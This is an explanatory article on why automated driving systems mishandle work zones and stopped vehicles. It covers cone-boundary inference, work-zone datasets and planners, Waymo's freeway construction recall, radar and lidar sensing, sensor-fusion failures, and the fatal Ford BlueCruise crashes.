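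People can also look towards someone and fail to see them even when there is no glare. Sanocki, Islam and colleagues (2015) found in *Rapid scene perception with tragic consequences* that observers missed pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in traffic scenes, especially crowded ones. They attribute this to objects competing for limited processing in the first moments of a glance, which can cause an observer to miss a person near vehicles. A crash scene with several patrol cars, a tow truck and a row of cones is crowded in this way. A detector that examines every part of each frame doesn't have to choose where to look, so it has an advantage over a driver as long as the image is good.

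Expectation can make hazards harder to notice. *To Grasp the World at a Glance* describes how the gist of a scene guides attention towards likely places and away from others. Drivers don't expect pedestrians on a freeway. A driver who understands that there has been a crash will look for people on foot, while one who mistakes the brake lights for ordinary congestion may not.

Some police officers and road workers also believe in a "moth effect", in which flashing lights draw drivers towards them. Driving-simulator experiments published by Readinger and colleagues in 2002 provide some support, because people who kept their gaze to one side tended to drift in that direction. A light bar on a dark road draws the eye, so a driver who stares at it might drift towards it.

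Crashes into parked patrol cars are weak evidence for the claim, however, because a drunk or sleepy driver may leave the lane anyway. Drivers may also mistake the patrol car's tail lights for a moving car's and follow them onto the shoulder. None of these explanations requires much steering, since a heading error of 1.9° is enough to hit a patrol car 3.5 m to the side and 105 m ahead. Bullough and colleagues couldn't test for drift because their observers weren't driving. A test on a closed track could compare how far drivers stray from the centre of their lane with the lights off, steady and flashing.

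## How vehicles recognise a work zone and find a path through it

An automated vehicle can detect every cone in a work zone and still drive into the closed lane. Each cone blocks a patch of road only about 40 cm wide, so software has to infer that a row of cones closes the lane from their positions relative to each other and to the road. Human drivers recognise this at a glance.

The software also has to decide which information to follow, because a temporary sign can override both the old lane markings and the stored map. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) shows a sequence in which a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, then changes it to "SLOW" as a truck passes. The right response changes from waiting to driving on, although the road layout stays the same.

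### Turning cones into a boundary

Suppose a crew closes the right lane of a freeway with two lanes, each 3.6 m wide. Ten cones, 20 m apart, form a taper 180 m long that runs from the right edge of the closed lane to the line between the lanes. Each cone therefore stands 0.4 m farther left than the one before. Beyond the taper, more cones stand 40 m apart along that line.

From a distance, the start of the taper looks much like a harmless row of cones on the shoulder, because it moves only 2 cm sideways for every metre of road, a slope of 0.02. If the software's estimate of each cone's sideways position has a typical error σ of 0.3 m, the slope calculated from two neighbouring cones has an error of √2 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.021, as large as the slope itself. For a line fitted through several cones at distances dᵢ, with an average of d̄, the error is

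σ / √Σ(dᵢ − d̄)².

With five cones this comes to 0.3 / √4000 = 0.005, a quarter of the slope, which is small enough to recognise a taper. But the fifth cone stands 80 m beyond the first, so a system that detects cones out to 105 m and needs five of them won't recognise the taper until the first cone is 25 m away. It can recognise it sooner by combining many frames, if the errors differ from frame to frame, or by reading the signs ahead of the taper.

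Software can also group too many cones together. *WZPlanner* (Sahu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that draws an outline around nearby work-zone objects. This method can merge cones on opposite sides of the road into one boundary and report that the road is blocked when there is an open corridor between the two rows.

### One closure, several paths

The same closure is harder to handle when the stored map still shows the right lane as open and old lane lines remain on the asphalt. The old lines are from an earlier stage of the work that shifted traffic to the left, and they lie 1.2 m to the left of the original ones. The new cones stand on the original line.

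A car 1.9 m wide arrives in the right lane. The table shows where different rules would put it alongside the work area, measured from the centre of the right lane on the map.

| Rule | Centre of the car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the stored map | 0 m | The car drives along the closed lane |
| Follow the painted lines | 1.2 m left | The left side of the car hits the cones |
| Average the map, paint and cones | 1.6 m left | The cones pass almost under the middle of the car |
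| Treat the cones as a boundary | 3.6 m left | The car stays in the open lane |
| Avoid each cone separately | Either lane | The car may change lanes through a gap |

The sources here describe different road layouts, so their average matches none of them. Averaging works when several sensors measure the same thing with small errors.

The last rule can fail even if the software locates every cone perfectly. To pass between two cones 40 m apart, a car 4.7 m long has to move about 2.3 m sideways (its own width plus a cone's) while travelling 35 m. At 25 m/s it has 1.4 s to do this, which means a sideways speed of about 1.6 m/s, as in a brisk lane change. If a truck brakes in the open lane and the closed lane is empty, a planner may route the car through the gap.

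A vehicle that always gave cones priority would make other mistakes, since cones also stand on sidewalks beside open lanes. Sahu and colleagues describe an earlier rule-based system that switches between following the map, the lane lines and the work-zone boundary. Engineers can inspect such rules, but the system must first identify the situation correctly, and the rules may not fit a layout nobody anticipated.

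### What labelled examples improve

Datasets for training driving software contain few work zones. nuScenes, one of the best known, has only 19 drives with work zones. Ghosh and colleagues built the ROADWork dataset to fill this gap. They outlined 15 kinds of objects, including drums, barriers, arrow boards and workers, and transcribed the temporary signs. They also used video to reconstruct the driver's path. Their 2024 paper describes 7,416 images, and the dataset now has 4,375 videos from 18 US cities, according to *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

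The researchers first tested two general detectors that accept object names as text, then trained a standard detector, Mask R-CNN, on ROADWork. The table shows the average precision, from 0 to 100, of the better general detector and the trained Mask R-CNN.

| Task | General detector | Trained on ROADWork |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision for work-zone objects | 4.2 | 30.4 |
| Average precision for specific kinds of sign | 1.1 | 25.0 |
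| Work-zone images found in BDD100K | 32 | 411 |
| Share of those images that were correct | 52.4% | 84.9% |

Training on the labelled examples raised scores by 26.2 points for objects and 23.9 for signs. The scores are still low, and the trained detector reached only 13.3 for small objects. Newer general detectors may do better than the two in this test.

Appearance also varies between cities. A detector given labels from only one city, even with a method meant to adapt it to new places, scored 20.7 points lower on vertical panels (upright striped markers) than one trained on all the cities.

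A vehicle with a better detection score may not drive better. Average precision counts every cone equally, but missing the first three cones in a long row delays the lane change by 60 m, while missing one in the middle hardly matters if the software still recognises the row. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather, so they barely test detection of a closure at night.

In the test closest to driving, Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to predict the last 15 of 20 points on the driver's path across the image, given the first five. The network placed 75.3% of paths within 0.5° of the real path, but only 53.6% of end points within 0.5° of the real end point. At 105 m, an error of 0.5° is 0.9 m sideways, about half the width of a car.

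Some of the network's failures would matter in real driving. It sometimes selected the vehicle ahead as its destination, and it failed in heavily blocked work zones. In one sequence, it predicted a path through work-zone objects and corrected it only when the car was closer. However, the test can also count a safe path as an error, because the recorded path is only one of several that a driver could have taken.

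### Reusing past failures

Liao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, tested six models on ROADWork, three of them general vision-language models and three built for driving. They measured the average distance between the predicted points and the driver's path, and the distance at the last point. They counted a case as a failure if the average exceeded 50 pixels and the distance at the last point exceeded 100.

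The models failed in 68% of cases. The share of scenarios in which a model failed more than half the cases ranged from 70% for GPT-4o to 82% for SimLingo, a driving model.

Pixel errors are hard to interpret because the same number of pixels covers more metres farther from the camera. With the lens from the earlier examples, a sideways error of 50 pixels is 0.5 m at 20 m and 2.6 m at 105 m.

The researchers then looked for patterns in the failures. They converted each scene into a graph that recorded each object's direction (left, right or in front), distance and lane. Software grouped similar graphs, and people sorted the groups into eight patterns. These include lane shifts, overreaction to signs, and large work vehicles that interfere with the path.

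REACT-Drive stores a correction for each known failure. A vision-language model receives the image and the failed path, chooses the work-zone rules that apply, and writes a short program that adjusts the drivable area and picks a destination. The system checks that the destination is on the road and close to where the human driver went. If either check fails, the model tries again.

On the road, REACT-Drive would search this database for a similar scene and run the stored program. If it found no close match, the vision-language model would plan the path itself. The table gives the researchers' results on ROADWork.

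| Method | Average error | Final error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on ROADWork | 208 pixels | 384 pixels | 11% |
| Model without the work-zone rules | 201 pixels | 351 pixels | 3% |
| REACT-Drive | 55 pixels | 102 pixels | 4% |

REACT-Drive came much closer to the human path, but its average errors were still slightly above the study's own limits for a failure, and its collision rate was no better than that of the model without the rules. When the correct path borrowed another lane to get through the work zone, REACT-Drive had its smallest average error, 22 pixels, but its highest collision rate, 17%. Liao and colleagues explain that a correct path may have to pass close to work-zone objects.

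The fine-tuned model is a weak comparison because its simple average over the eight patterns is 194 pixels, compared with 146 for the same model without fine-tuning. The paper is also inconsistent about REACT-Drive's best result. One table attributes the 55 pixels to Qwen2.5-VL, while another attributes them to GPT-4o and lists 86 pixels for Qwen2.5-VL.

Retrieval works less well when the database has no scenes of the same pattern. On the eighth pattern, the final error was 275 pixels when the database covered only the other seven, and 127 pixels when it covered all eight. REACT-Drive has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.58 s per scene compared with 17.9 s for the fine-tuned model. A car moving at 30 m/s would travel about 17 m while REACT-Drive processed a scene, and about 537 m while the fine-tuned model did.

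The paper also reports tests with a "real vehicle" in 15 work zones, but these used 100 recorded images, and no car followed the predicted paths. Two of the researchers drew the correct paths on the images. REACT-Drive had about half the error of GPT-4o and no collisions, which suggests that the stored corrections transfer to new places.

### Explaining the manoeuvre before planning it

Jiang and colleagues object that retrieval corrects a model's output without teaching it to reason about work zones. They argue that vision-language models can detect cones but base their decisions on more familiar things, such as traffic lights and pedestrians. WorkDrive, published in July 2026, trains a model on explanations that link each manoeuvre to its causes.

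Other models generate the explanations. Detectors list the objects in a frame and mark those close to the path the human driver later took. A vision-language model then picks the driver's decision from a list of 28, such as slowing down or merging left. Next, it identifies the causes without seeing later frames, which is meant to keep it from inferring them from the outcome. This safeguard is incomplete because the choice of marked objects depends on the driver's later path.

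The annotating model then writes a short explanation from the text alone, and GPT-5.2 grades it. The researchers kept explanations that scored at least 8 out of 10. A person who checked 100 of them agreed with GPT-5.2's pass or fail decision in 92 cases.

The driving model, Qwen3-VL-8B, takes three frames and the car's recent path as input. It learns to write an explanation, state one of five steering intentions, such as "steer left", and predict a path of 15 points. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model when the curve of the predicted path matches the stated intention. The table shows the effect of each step on 2,032 test samples from 110 clips.

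| Model | Average error | Final error | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 16.1 pixels | 47.2 pixels | 17.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on paths | 12.1 pixels | 42.3 pixels | 14.7% |
| With explanations | 11.9 pixels | 41.5 pixels | 12.3% |
| With steering intentions too | 11.0 pixels | 38.4 pixels | 11.5% |
| With the reward for matching | 10.7 pixels | 35.9 pixels | 7.0% |

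The explanations alone reduced the average error by only 2%. The 9% improvement that the researchers attribute to causal reasoning also includes the effect of the steering intentions. Adding detected objects to the annotation process lowered the average error at that stage from 11.4 to 11.0 pixels, but the share of paths that hit an obstacle rose from 10.7% to 11.5%.

The largest drop in collisions came from rewarding the model when its planned path matched its stated intention. The model gets the full reward even if the intention is wrong, for example when it states "go straight" and plans a straight path into the cones. The drop suggests that some of the earlier errors occurred because the model stated a sensible intention but planned a path that didn't follow it.

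Even the best version sent one path in 14 into an obstacle. The test also used recorded clips, so a bad prediction never moved the car into a worse position for the next frame. The two studies used different inputs and test samples, so the errors aren't directly comparable with REACT-Drive's, though they look much smaller. Jiang and colleagues couldn't run REACT-Drive on their own test because its code wasn't public.

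### Predicting the boundary and the path together

WZPlanner, published by Sahu and colleagues in September 2026, takes a more geometric approach. Its network, BoundaryFormer++, predicts lane lines, work-zone boundaries and possible paths together, as curves measured in metres on the ground. Engineers can therefore check whether the network found the row of cones that should have shaped its path.

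The network has ten outputs reserved for lane lines, six for work-zone boundaries and one for the path. An earlier version without these fixed roles often confused work-zone boundaries with lane lines. The network represents each line, boundary and path as a curve of 38 points between 1.5 and 100 m ahead. The farthest point is just short of the 105 m a car needs to stop from 30 m/s. The path output contains two possible paths, and a route command of left, right or straight selects one.

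The researchers trained the network on images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and then tested its driving in the same simulator. This is a harder test than a recorded clip, because each steering error changes the next camera images. They built 76 work-zone scenarios and ran each in clear weather, fog and a storm, for a total of 228 routes. The driving score is the percentage of a route completed, multiplied by a factor that falls with each collision or other infraction.

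| Model | Driving score | Perfect routes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundaryFormer++ with camera and lidar | 64.5 | 76 | 47 |
| BoundaryFormer++ with camera | 62.8 | 69 | 47 |
| SimLingo | 60.5 | 87 | 71 |
| TransFuser++ | 26.0 | 3 | 261 |

BoundaryFormer++ had fewer collisions than SimLingo, but SimLingo completed more routes perfectly. The difference in driving score could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the camera-and-lidar version's lead over SimLingo ran from −2.9 to 13.0 points when the researchers accounted for repeated runs of the same layout.

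The comparison also favours BoundaryFormer++ because SimLingo had no extra training on these work zones. The "camera" version uses a separate lidar to control its speed and stop for obstacles, so its collision count doesn't measure what the camera could do alone. The cars drove at no more than 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), far below freeway speed.

The camera version of BoundaryFormer++ processes a frame in 9.6 ms, while SimLingo takes 727 ms. At 30 m/s, a car travels 0.3 m while BoundaryFormer++ processes a frame and 22 m while SimLingo does.

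Its main weakness appears in unfamiliar places. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The camera version scored 0.72 on work-zone boundaries in the two simulated towns it was trained on and 0.17 in four others. In one of the new towns, lowering the detection threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised an F1 score from 0.08 to 0.36. The network had detected many of the boundaries, but with such low confidence that the software discarded them.

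After further training, the camera version scored 0.51 for work-zone boundaries and 0.99 for paths in a real night sequence that it hadn't seen. The network missed many boundaries but predicted nearly every path, so it probably relies on other cues, such as the general direction of the road. Those cues could fail at a closure that sends traffic somewhere unexpected.

### Waymo's freeway recall

Waymo's robotaxis made related mistakes on real freeways. The best account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The recall covers all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

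The first six cases happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The robotaxis didn't recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars noticed and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven robotaxis entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. They drove between the cones separating the closed lane from the one beside it. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the causes. On 8 June, the company's safety board decided on a recall. According to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, no injuries or deaths were reported.

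The cases came in clusters, probably because the cars share their software. If one robotaxi mishandles a closure, the next is likely to mishandle it too, whereas human drivers make more varied mistakes. The report doesn't include the number of closures the fleet passed correctly, so the 13 cases don't give a failure rate.

Waymo began the software update for its recalled vehicles on 16 June, according to its amended recall report of 2 July. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), based on Waymo's notice of 12 June, still described the remedy as under development on 17 June. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every recalled vehicle had the update by 29 June.

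The update improves recognition of freeway work zones and gives them priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a work zone, so the software can respond before it is certain. Waymo changed its procedures for identifying planned construction and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters a work zone.

Installing the update completed the recall. Freeway service had resumed, but a ban in November stopped it again in California, where the seven May cases happened.

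### Detection or comprehension

Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. A hypothetical calculation shows why these causes are hard to separate. Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 40 to staying behind a braking truck. The penalty for moving into the closed lane is 10 for crossing a line, plus 80 times the estimated probability that the lane is closed.

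If the software puts that probability at 0.3, moving over has a cost of 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34, so the car enters the closed lane. Better recognition could raise the probability to 0.9, which would bring the cost to 82. Giving closures a higher priority could instead raise the penalty from 80 to 200, which would bring the cost to 70. Either change keeps the car behind the truck, so an observer who saw only the car's path couldn't tell whether the probability or the penalty had been too low.

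The Bay Area cases suggest that the cars had detected the cones. In the worked example, a car making an ordinary 6 s lane change at 25 m/s would straddle the line of cones for about 60 m, so it would usually hit one if the software ignored them. If the seven cars passed between cones without touching any, they had probably treated the cones as obstacles but missed, or given too little weight to, the closed lane they marked. This inference depends on the actual speeds and cone spacing, and Waymo's report doesn't say whether any car touched a cone.

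Another Waymo recall gives clearer evidence that detecting a hazard isn't enough. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars could slow but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to drive through.

The Phoenix cases are easier to explain as a recognition failure, because the cars didn't recognise the ramp signs. That could mean the software never detected a sign, couldn't read it, or read it without connecting it to the ramp. Reading is a known weakness. A text reader tested by Ghosh and colleagues got 13% of the words right on signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and about 34% when the signs were enlarged first. With the lens from the earlier examples, a sign 1.2 m wide appears less than 32 pixels wide beyond 75 m.

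ROADWork also tests fairly directly whether better perception improves the path. Ghosh and colleagues trained the same path predictor twice, changing only the network that labels the parts of the image. The share of predicted paths within 0.5° of the driver's rose from 67.2% with a network trained on ordinary streets to 75.3% with one trained on work-zone objects. Perception therefore accounted for part of the problem, at least for that predictor.

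In the same paper, however, a vision-language model fine-tuned to describe work zones gained little from better detection. It scored 46.6 out of 100 for agreement with human descriptions when a detector supplied the list of objects, and 49.9 when the list came from human labels, so perfect detection would have added only about three points. The rest of the shortfall from 100 had other causes, which may include differences in what people choose to mention.

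Jiang and colleagues argue more strongly that comprehension is the problem, but their main evidence is an example scene in which models detect the cones and still plan a bad path. Their results don't show whether training improved detection, reasoning or both.

*ReactBench-AD* (2026) suggests that a driving model can detect and understand a hazard yet fail to plan around it. The study inserts hazards into a car's path and measures how much the planned path changes. When a crossing pedestrian was added, more than a third of the paths from one model, AutoVLA, moved by less than 5 cm on average. Two Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. The researchers attribute most of these models' failures to "miscommunication" between the part that reasons and the part that produces the path. Even when told to stop immediately, both models collided in most samples.

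That result is consistent with WorkDrive, which improved when it was rewarded for choosing a path that matched its intention. However, the result concerns sudden obstacles rather than lane closures, and Waymo's software may be built quite differently.

Waymo could narrow down the cause by replaying its 13 cases with parts of the software's output corrected. Engineers could first add any cones and signs the software missed. If the planned path still entered the work zone, they could then label the lane as closed. If that didn't help either, the fault would lie in the planner's priorities or in how it turned a decision into a path. The public recall report doesn't mention such a test.

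## What radar and lidar add, and where sensor fusion still fails

Waymo's robotaxis carry radar and lidar as well as cameras, and they still drove into closed freeway lanes. The extra sensors mainly help a vehicle locate objects, which is hard to do from camera images alone.

### Distance from a flat image

If the software knows an object's real width *W*, it can calculate the distance from the width *w* in pixels and the focal length *f*:

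d = f · W / w

With the 2,000-pixel focal length from the earlier examples, a patrol car 1.9 m wide covers 36 pixels at 105 m. If the software mistakes it for a truck 2.5 m wide, it calculates the distance as 2,000 × 2.5 / 36 = 139 m and brakes too late.

Software can estimate the distance to a parked car without knowing the car's size by measuring how much its image grows as the vehicle approaches. A vehicle at 30 m/s covers 15 m in half a second, and in that time the image of the parked car grows from 36.2 to 42.2 pixels. The remaining distance is 15 × 36.2 / 6.0, or about 90 m. If glare blurs the car's edges and the software measures a growth of 7 pixels instead of 6, the estimate drops to 78 m.

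Two cameras side by side can estimate distance from the shift between their images, as human eyes do at short range. With cameras 30 cm apart and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the shift at 105 m is 2,000 × 0.3 / 105 = 5.7 pixels, and an error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 9 m. This distance error grows with the square of the distance.

A depth network combines such cues to estimate a distance for every pixel. Developers often train it on images paired with lidar measurements, so even a vision-only car may use a network trained on lidar data from the developer's test cars. The learned cues can produce wrong estimates in scenes unlike the training data.

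Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and uses the same images to estimate the probability that each is filled. It can therefore mark an overturned trailer that the object detector has no class for.

The network detects objects less reliably at long range because its depth estimates are poor. Suppose it assigns a 100% probability to an object being ahead but can only place it within a 10 m stretch. If it spreads that probability evenly over 25 cubes of 40 cm, each cube gets 4%, and a threshold of 50% would discard them all. Designers can use larger cubes farther away, but these give a less precise position.

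### What radar and lidar measure directly

A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light takes 0.7 µs to reach a car 105 m away and return, and a timing error of a billionth of a second changes the distance by only 15 cm. A radar does something similar with radio waves. It also measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes:

shift = 2v / λ

Radar and lidar emit their own signals, so they work in complete darkness. A police light bar can't saturate a radar, and it has little effect on a lidar that accepts only light of its own wavelength. Radar can also measure closing speed from the frequency shift of the echo. At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radars, the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so a closing speed of 30 m/s shifts the echo by about 15,400 Hz.

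Small objects are still difficult for lidar to detect. If a lidar takes a reading every 0.1° horizontally and every 0.3° vertically, its points at 105 m are 18 cm apart horizontally and 55 cm apart vertically. At that distance, a patrol car gets 20 to 30 points and a cone gets about two. A road flare lying on the asphalt probably falls between two rows of points. Reflective bands on cones and signs help because they return a much stronger echo than plastic or asphalt.

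### Why a radar system may ignore a fire engine

When a car travels at 30 m/s, it approaches a stopped fire engine and an overhead sign at the same 30 m/s. The radar software subtracts the car's own speed and gets zero for both, as it does for bridges and guardrails. Older radars measure height poorly or not at all, and their beams are wide. A 4° beam is 7 m wide at 105 m, which is about two lanes.

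The sign's height slightly reduces its closing speed. If it hangs 5 m above the radar, the speed along the line of sight at 105 m is 30 × cos 2.7° = 29.97 m/s, and the 0.03 m/s difference is too small for a typical car radar to detect. At 20 m the difference reaches 0.9 m/s, but by then the car has no room to stop.

Ignoring stationary echoes prevents a lot of false braking. Suppose a car passes one sign or bridge per kilometre and mistakes one in 10,000 for a vehicle, while it meets a vehicle stopped in its lane once every 50,000 km. Five of every six braking events would be false. Carrier Management quotes the engineer Phil Koopman making this point about the Culver City crash, in which a Tesla with radar hit a parked fire truck and warned its driver only 0.49 s before impact. The article also reports that more than 80 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained of unwanted emergency braking.

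Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, direction and speed. A radar beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width, so a 1° beam needs an antenna about 22 cm across. Manufacturers approach this beam width by combining the signals of many small antennas. At 105 m, a 1° beam is 1.8 m tall, which is narrow enough to separate the sign from the fire engine.

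*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from imaging radar in fog and rain, including when it replaced a degraded lidar. Most of the tests were simulated and involved several vehicles sharing data. Imaging radar can also show an object where there is none when an echo bounces off something like a guardrail. *RAF* (2026), a study of camera, lidar and radar fusion, notes that these multipath reflections can remain even in good weather.

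### Early, middle and late fusion

Early fusion combines the measurements before any network interprets them. The software matches a lidar scan to an image taken at nearly the same time, calculates where each lidar point falls in the image, and assigns the point's distance to that pixel. This works only if the sensors are aligned. An error of 0.5° between the camera and the lidar shifts the points by 17 pixels with the lens above, while a cone at 105 m is 13 pixels tall. The cone's distance is then assigned to pixels that show the road behind it. The scan and image must also be close in time, since a car at 30 m/s moves 1.5 m in 50 ms.

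In middle fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features. The software places both sets on an overhead map of the road, and another network combines them and draws the boxes. That network can correct small misalignments and combine evidence that would be too weak from either sensor alone. It can also learn to rely more on whichever sensor was more useful in training. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) warns that when one sensor is blocked, many such systems also extract less information from the other.

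Late fusion gives each sensor its own detector and merges the finished lists of objects. Engineers can inspect each list, but they need a rule for when the lists differ. Suppose the camera misses 10% of stopped vehicles, the radar misses 20%, and the misses are independent. A system that brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle misses 2%. A system that brakes only when both report one misses 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), but it brakes far less often for vehicles that aren't there. If darkness raises the camera's miss rate to 60%, the first system misses 12% and the second misses 68%, because the second can't use the radar to make up for what the camera misses.

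Choosing the more confident detector is unreliable, because a score of 0.8 from one network may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with three parts of one system, one using camera features, one using lidar features and one using both. Mean average precision was 70.3 with a single combined part, but 33.4 when the most confident of the three was chosen.

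Smoke from road flares and spray from wet roads can also make sensors conflict. The particles or droplets reflect part of each laser pulse, so a lidar may report a solid object in a drivable lane. If a plume lets 30% of the light through in each direction, the lidar also receives only 9% of the echo it would get in clear air from a car behind the plume. Many lidars record several echoes per pulse, which helps them detect the car. Filters can delete the scattered points from smoke or spray, but they may also delete a distant cone, which produces only a few points. Radar passes through smoke almost unaffected because its waves are much longer than the particles are wide.

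### What happens when a sensor fails

Park and colleagues tested fusion models on nuScenes, a public set of drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The table shows each model's mean average precision when they removed all the data from one kind of sensor. MoME is their model, and the other three are earlier.

| Model | Both sensors | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
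| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |

BEVFusion scored near zero without lidar because it had learned to depend on it. The images were still useful, since DETR3D, a model built for cameras alone, scored 34.9. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in their own copy of BEVFusion, whose score fell from 66.9 to 1.1 without lidar.

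Training with missing sensors reduces this dependence. MoME trains without camera data in a third of cases and without lidar data in another third, and learns to choose which features to use for each possible object. *MambaFusion* (2026), which also dropped sensors in training, kept 85.2% of its score without cameras and 67.3% without lidar.

A light bar at night makes part of the camera image wrong, which can be harder to handle than losing the camera entirely. Essl and colleagues measured how faulty data affects BEVFusion using the nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. BEVFusion scored 70.3 on clean data.

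| Fault | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 63.4 | 30.5 |
| Fog in the camera images | 64.8 | 34.5 |
| Sensors out of alignment | 58.4 | 42.4 |
| Sensors out of time | 62.8 | 46.8 |
| Motion blur | 66.9 | 49.9 |

With no camera images, the same model scored 53.6. Severe fog in the images therefore lowered the score more than losing them did, assuming the lidar data stayed clean, as the paper's label "camera fog" suggests. Essl and colleagues' improved model had the same weakness, scoring 69.6 on lidar alone and 35.7 in severe fog, because it switches to lidar only when the images are missing.

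MoME can use lidar alone for any object, but it rarely did so when the images were poor. It used combined camera and lidar features for 94% of possible objects in both clean data and artificial sun glare, and for 99% at night. Its night score of 43.0 was barely above CMT's 42.8 and below the 45.1 of another model, GraphBEV. MoME's training included examples with missing sensors but none with dazzled sensors.

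*SARFusion* (2026) similarly criticizes many robust methods for being built around faults chosen in advance. None of the faults in these tests was a flashing light, and a model that handles fog may not handle a camera whose images alternate between good and bad about once a second.

Even less evidence exists about combining cameras with radar, as many driver-assistance systems do. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five such fusion methods against deliberate attacks, and its authors knew of no earlier systematic study of how robust these methods are.

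### The BlueCruise crashes

In 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es, each equipped with a camera and radar, hit stopped vehicles in separate fatal crashes. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) is the final report on both crashes.

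In San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The two crashes, both at night, killed three people, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered.

According to the NTSB, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control, the part of BlueCruise that controls speed, to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. "Stationary" meant a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the limit at 62 mph, but both cars were going faster than either limit. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. The owner's manual didn't mention the limit.

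Automatic emergency braking was a separate system with no such cut-off. It needed high confidence from the camera and radar together, similar to the stricter rule in the example above.

The Philadelphia car saved two seconds of data. It recorded a moving vehicle 2.0 and 1.8 s before the impact, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped Hyundai. It detected the Hyundai only 0.4 s before the impact. The camera had detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from the radar. The system's confidence in the detection was too low to trigger braking. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 s, but investigators couldn't tell whether the driver received it.

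By then the confidence rule made little difference, because the car was travelling at 71 mph (31.7 m/s) with 12.7 m left, and braking at 6 m/s² over that distance would have slowed it only to about 29 m/s. The more serious failure came earlier. The driver's line of sight to the Hyundai was at least 160 m, or about 5 s of travel at that speed, although the swerving car may have blocked part of it. The recording is too short to show when the Hyundai came into view, and it covers only the vehicle the system had chosen as the one ahead. It therefore can't show whether the software discarded an earlier radar echo.

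Ford said it would not expect current camera-and-radar braking systems to be confident enough to react to a stopped vehicle at night and at highway speed. The company also pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Together, these statements describe a functional insufficiency, meaning a limitation of the design rather than a malfunction.

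The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. One driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and the other was drunk and probably using a phone. In San Antonio, the NTSB listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were the driver's speed and Ford's failure to limit it. BlueCruise permitted hands-free driving in a work zone as long as the lane markings and width met its requirements.

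NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es in January 2025. The agency thinks limited detection of stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night was a likely factor in the collisions and in several near misses. Drivers had also reported having to brake hard because the cruise control hadn't reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford said the safeguards worked as designed and that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". News coverage since August 2026 has reported neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

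From September 2029, a new US standard will require emergency braking systems in most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the system only has to activate. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that starts braking 146 feet (45 m) before a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph, a speed at which serious injury is far less likely.

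### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla argues for a vision-only design because people drive by sight. Road builders design signs, lane markings and cones to be seen, so the information a driver needs must be visible. On this view, a car that hits a parked fire engine has misinterpreted its camera images and needs a better neural network.

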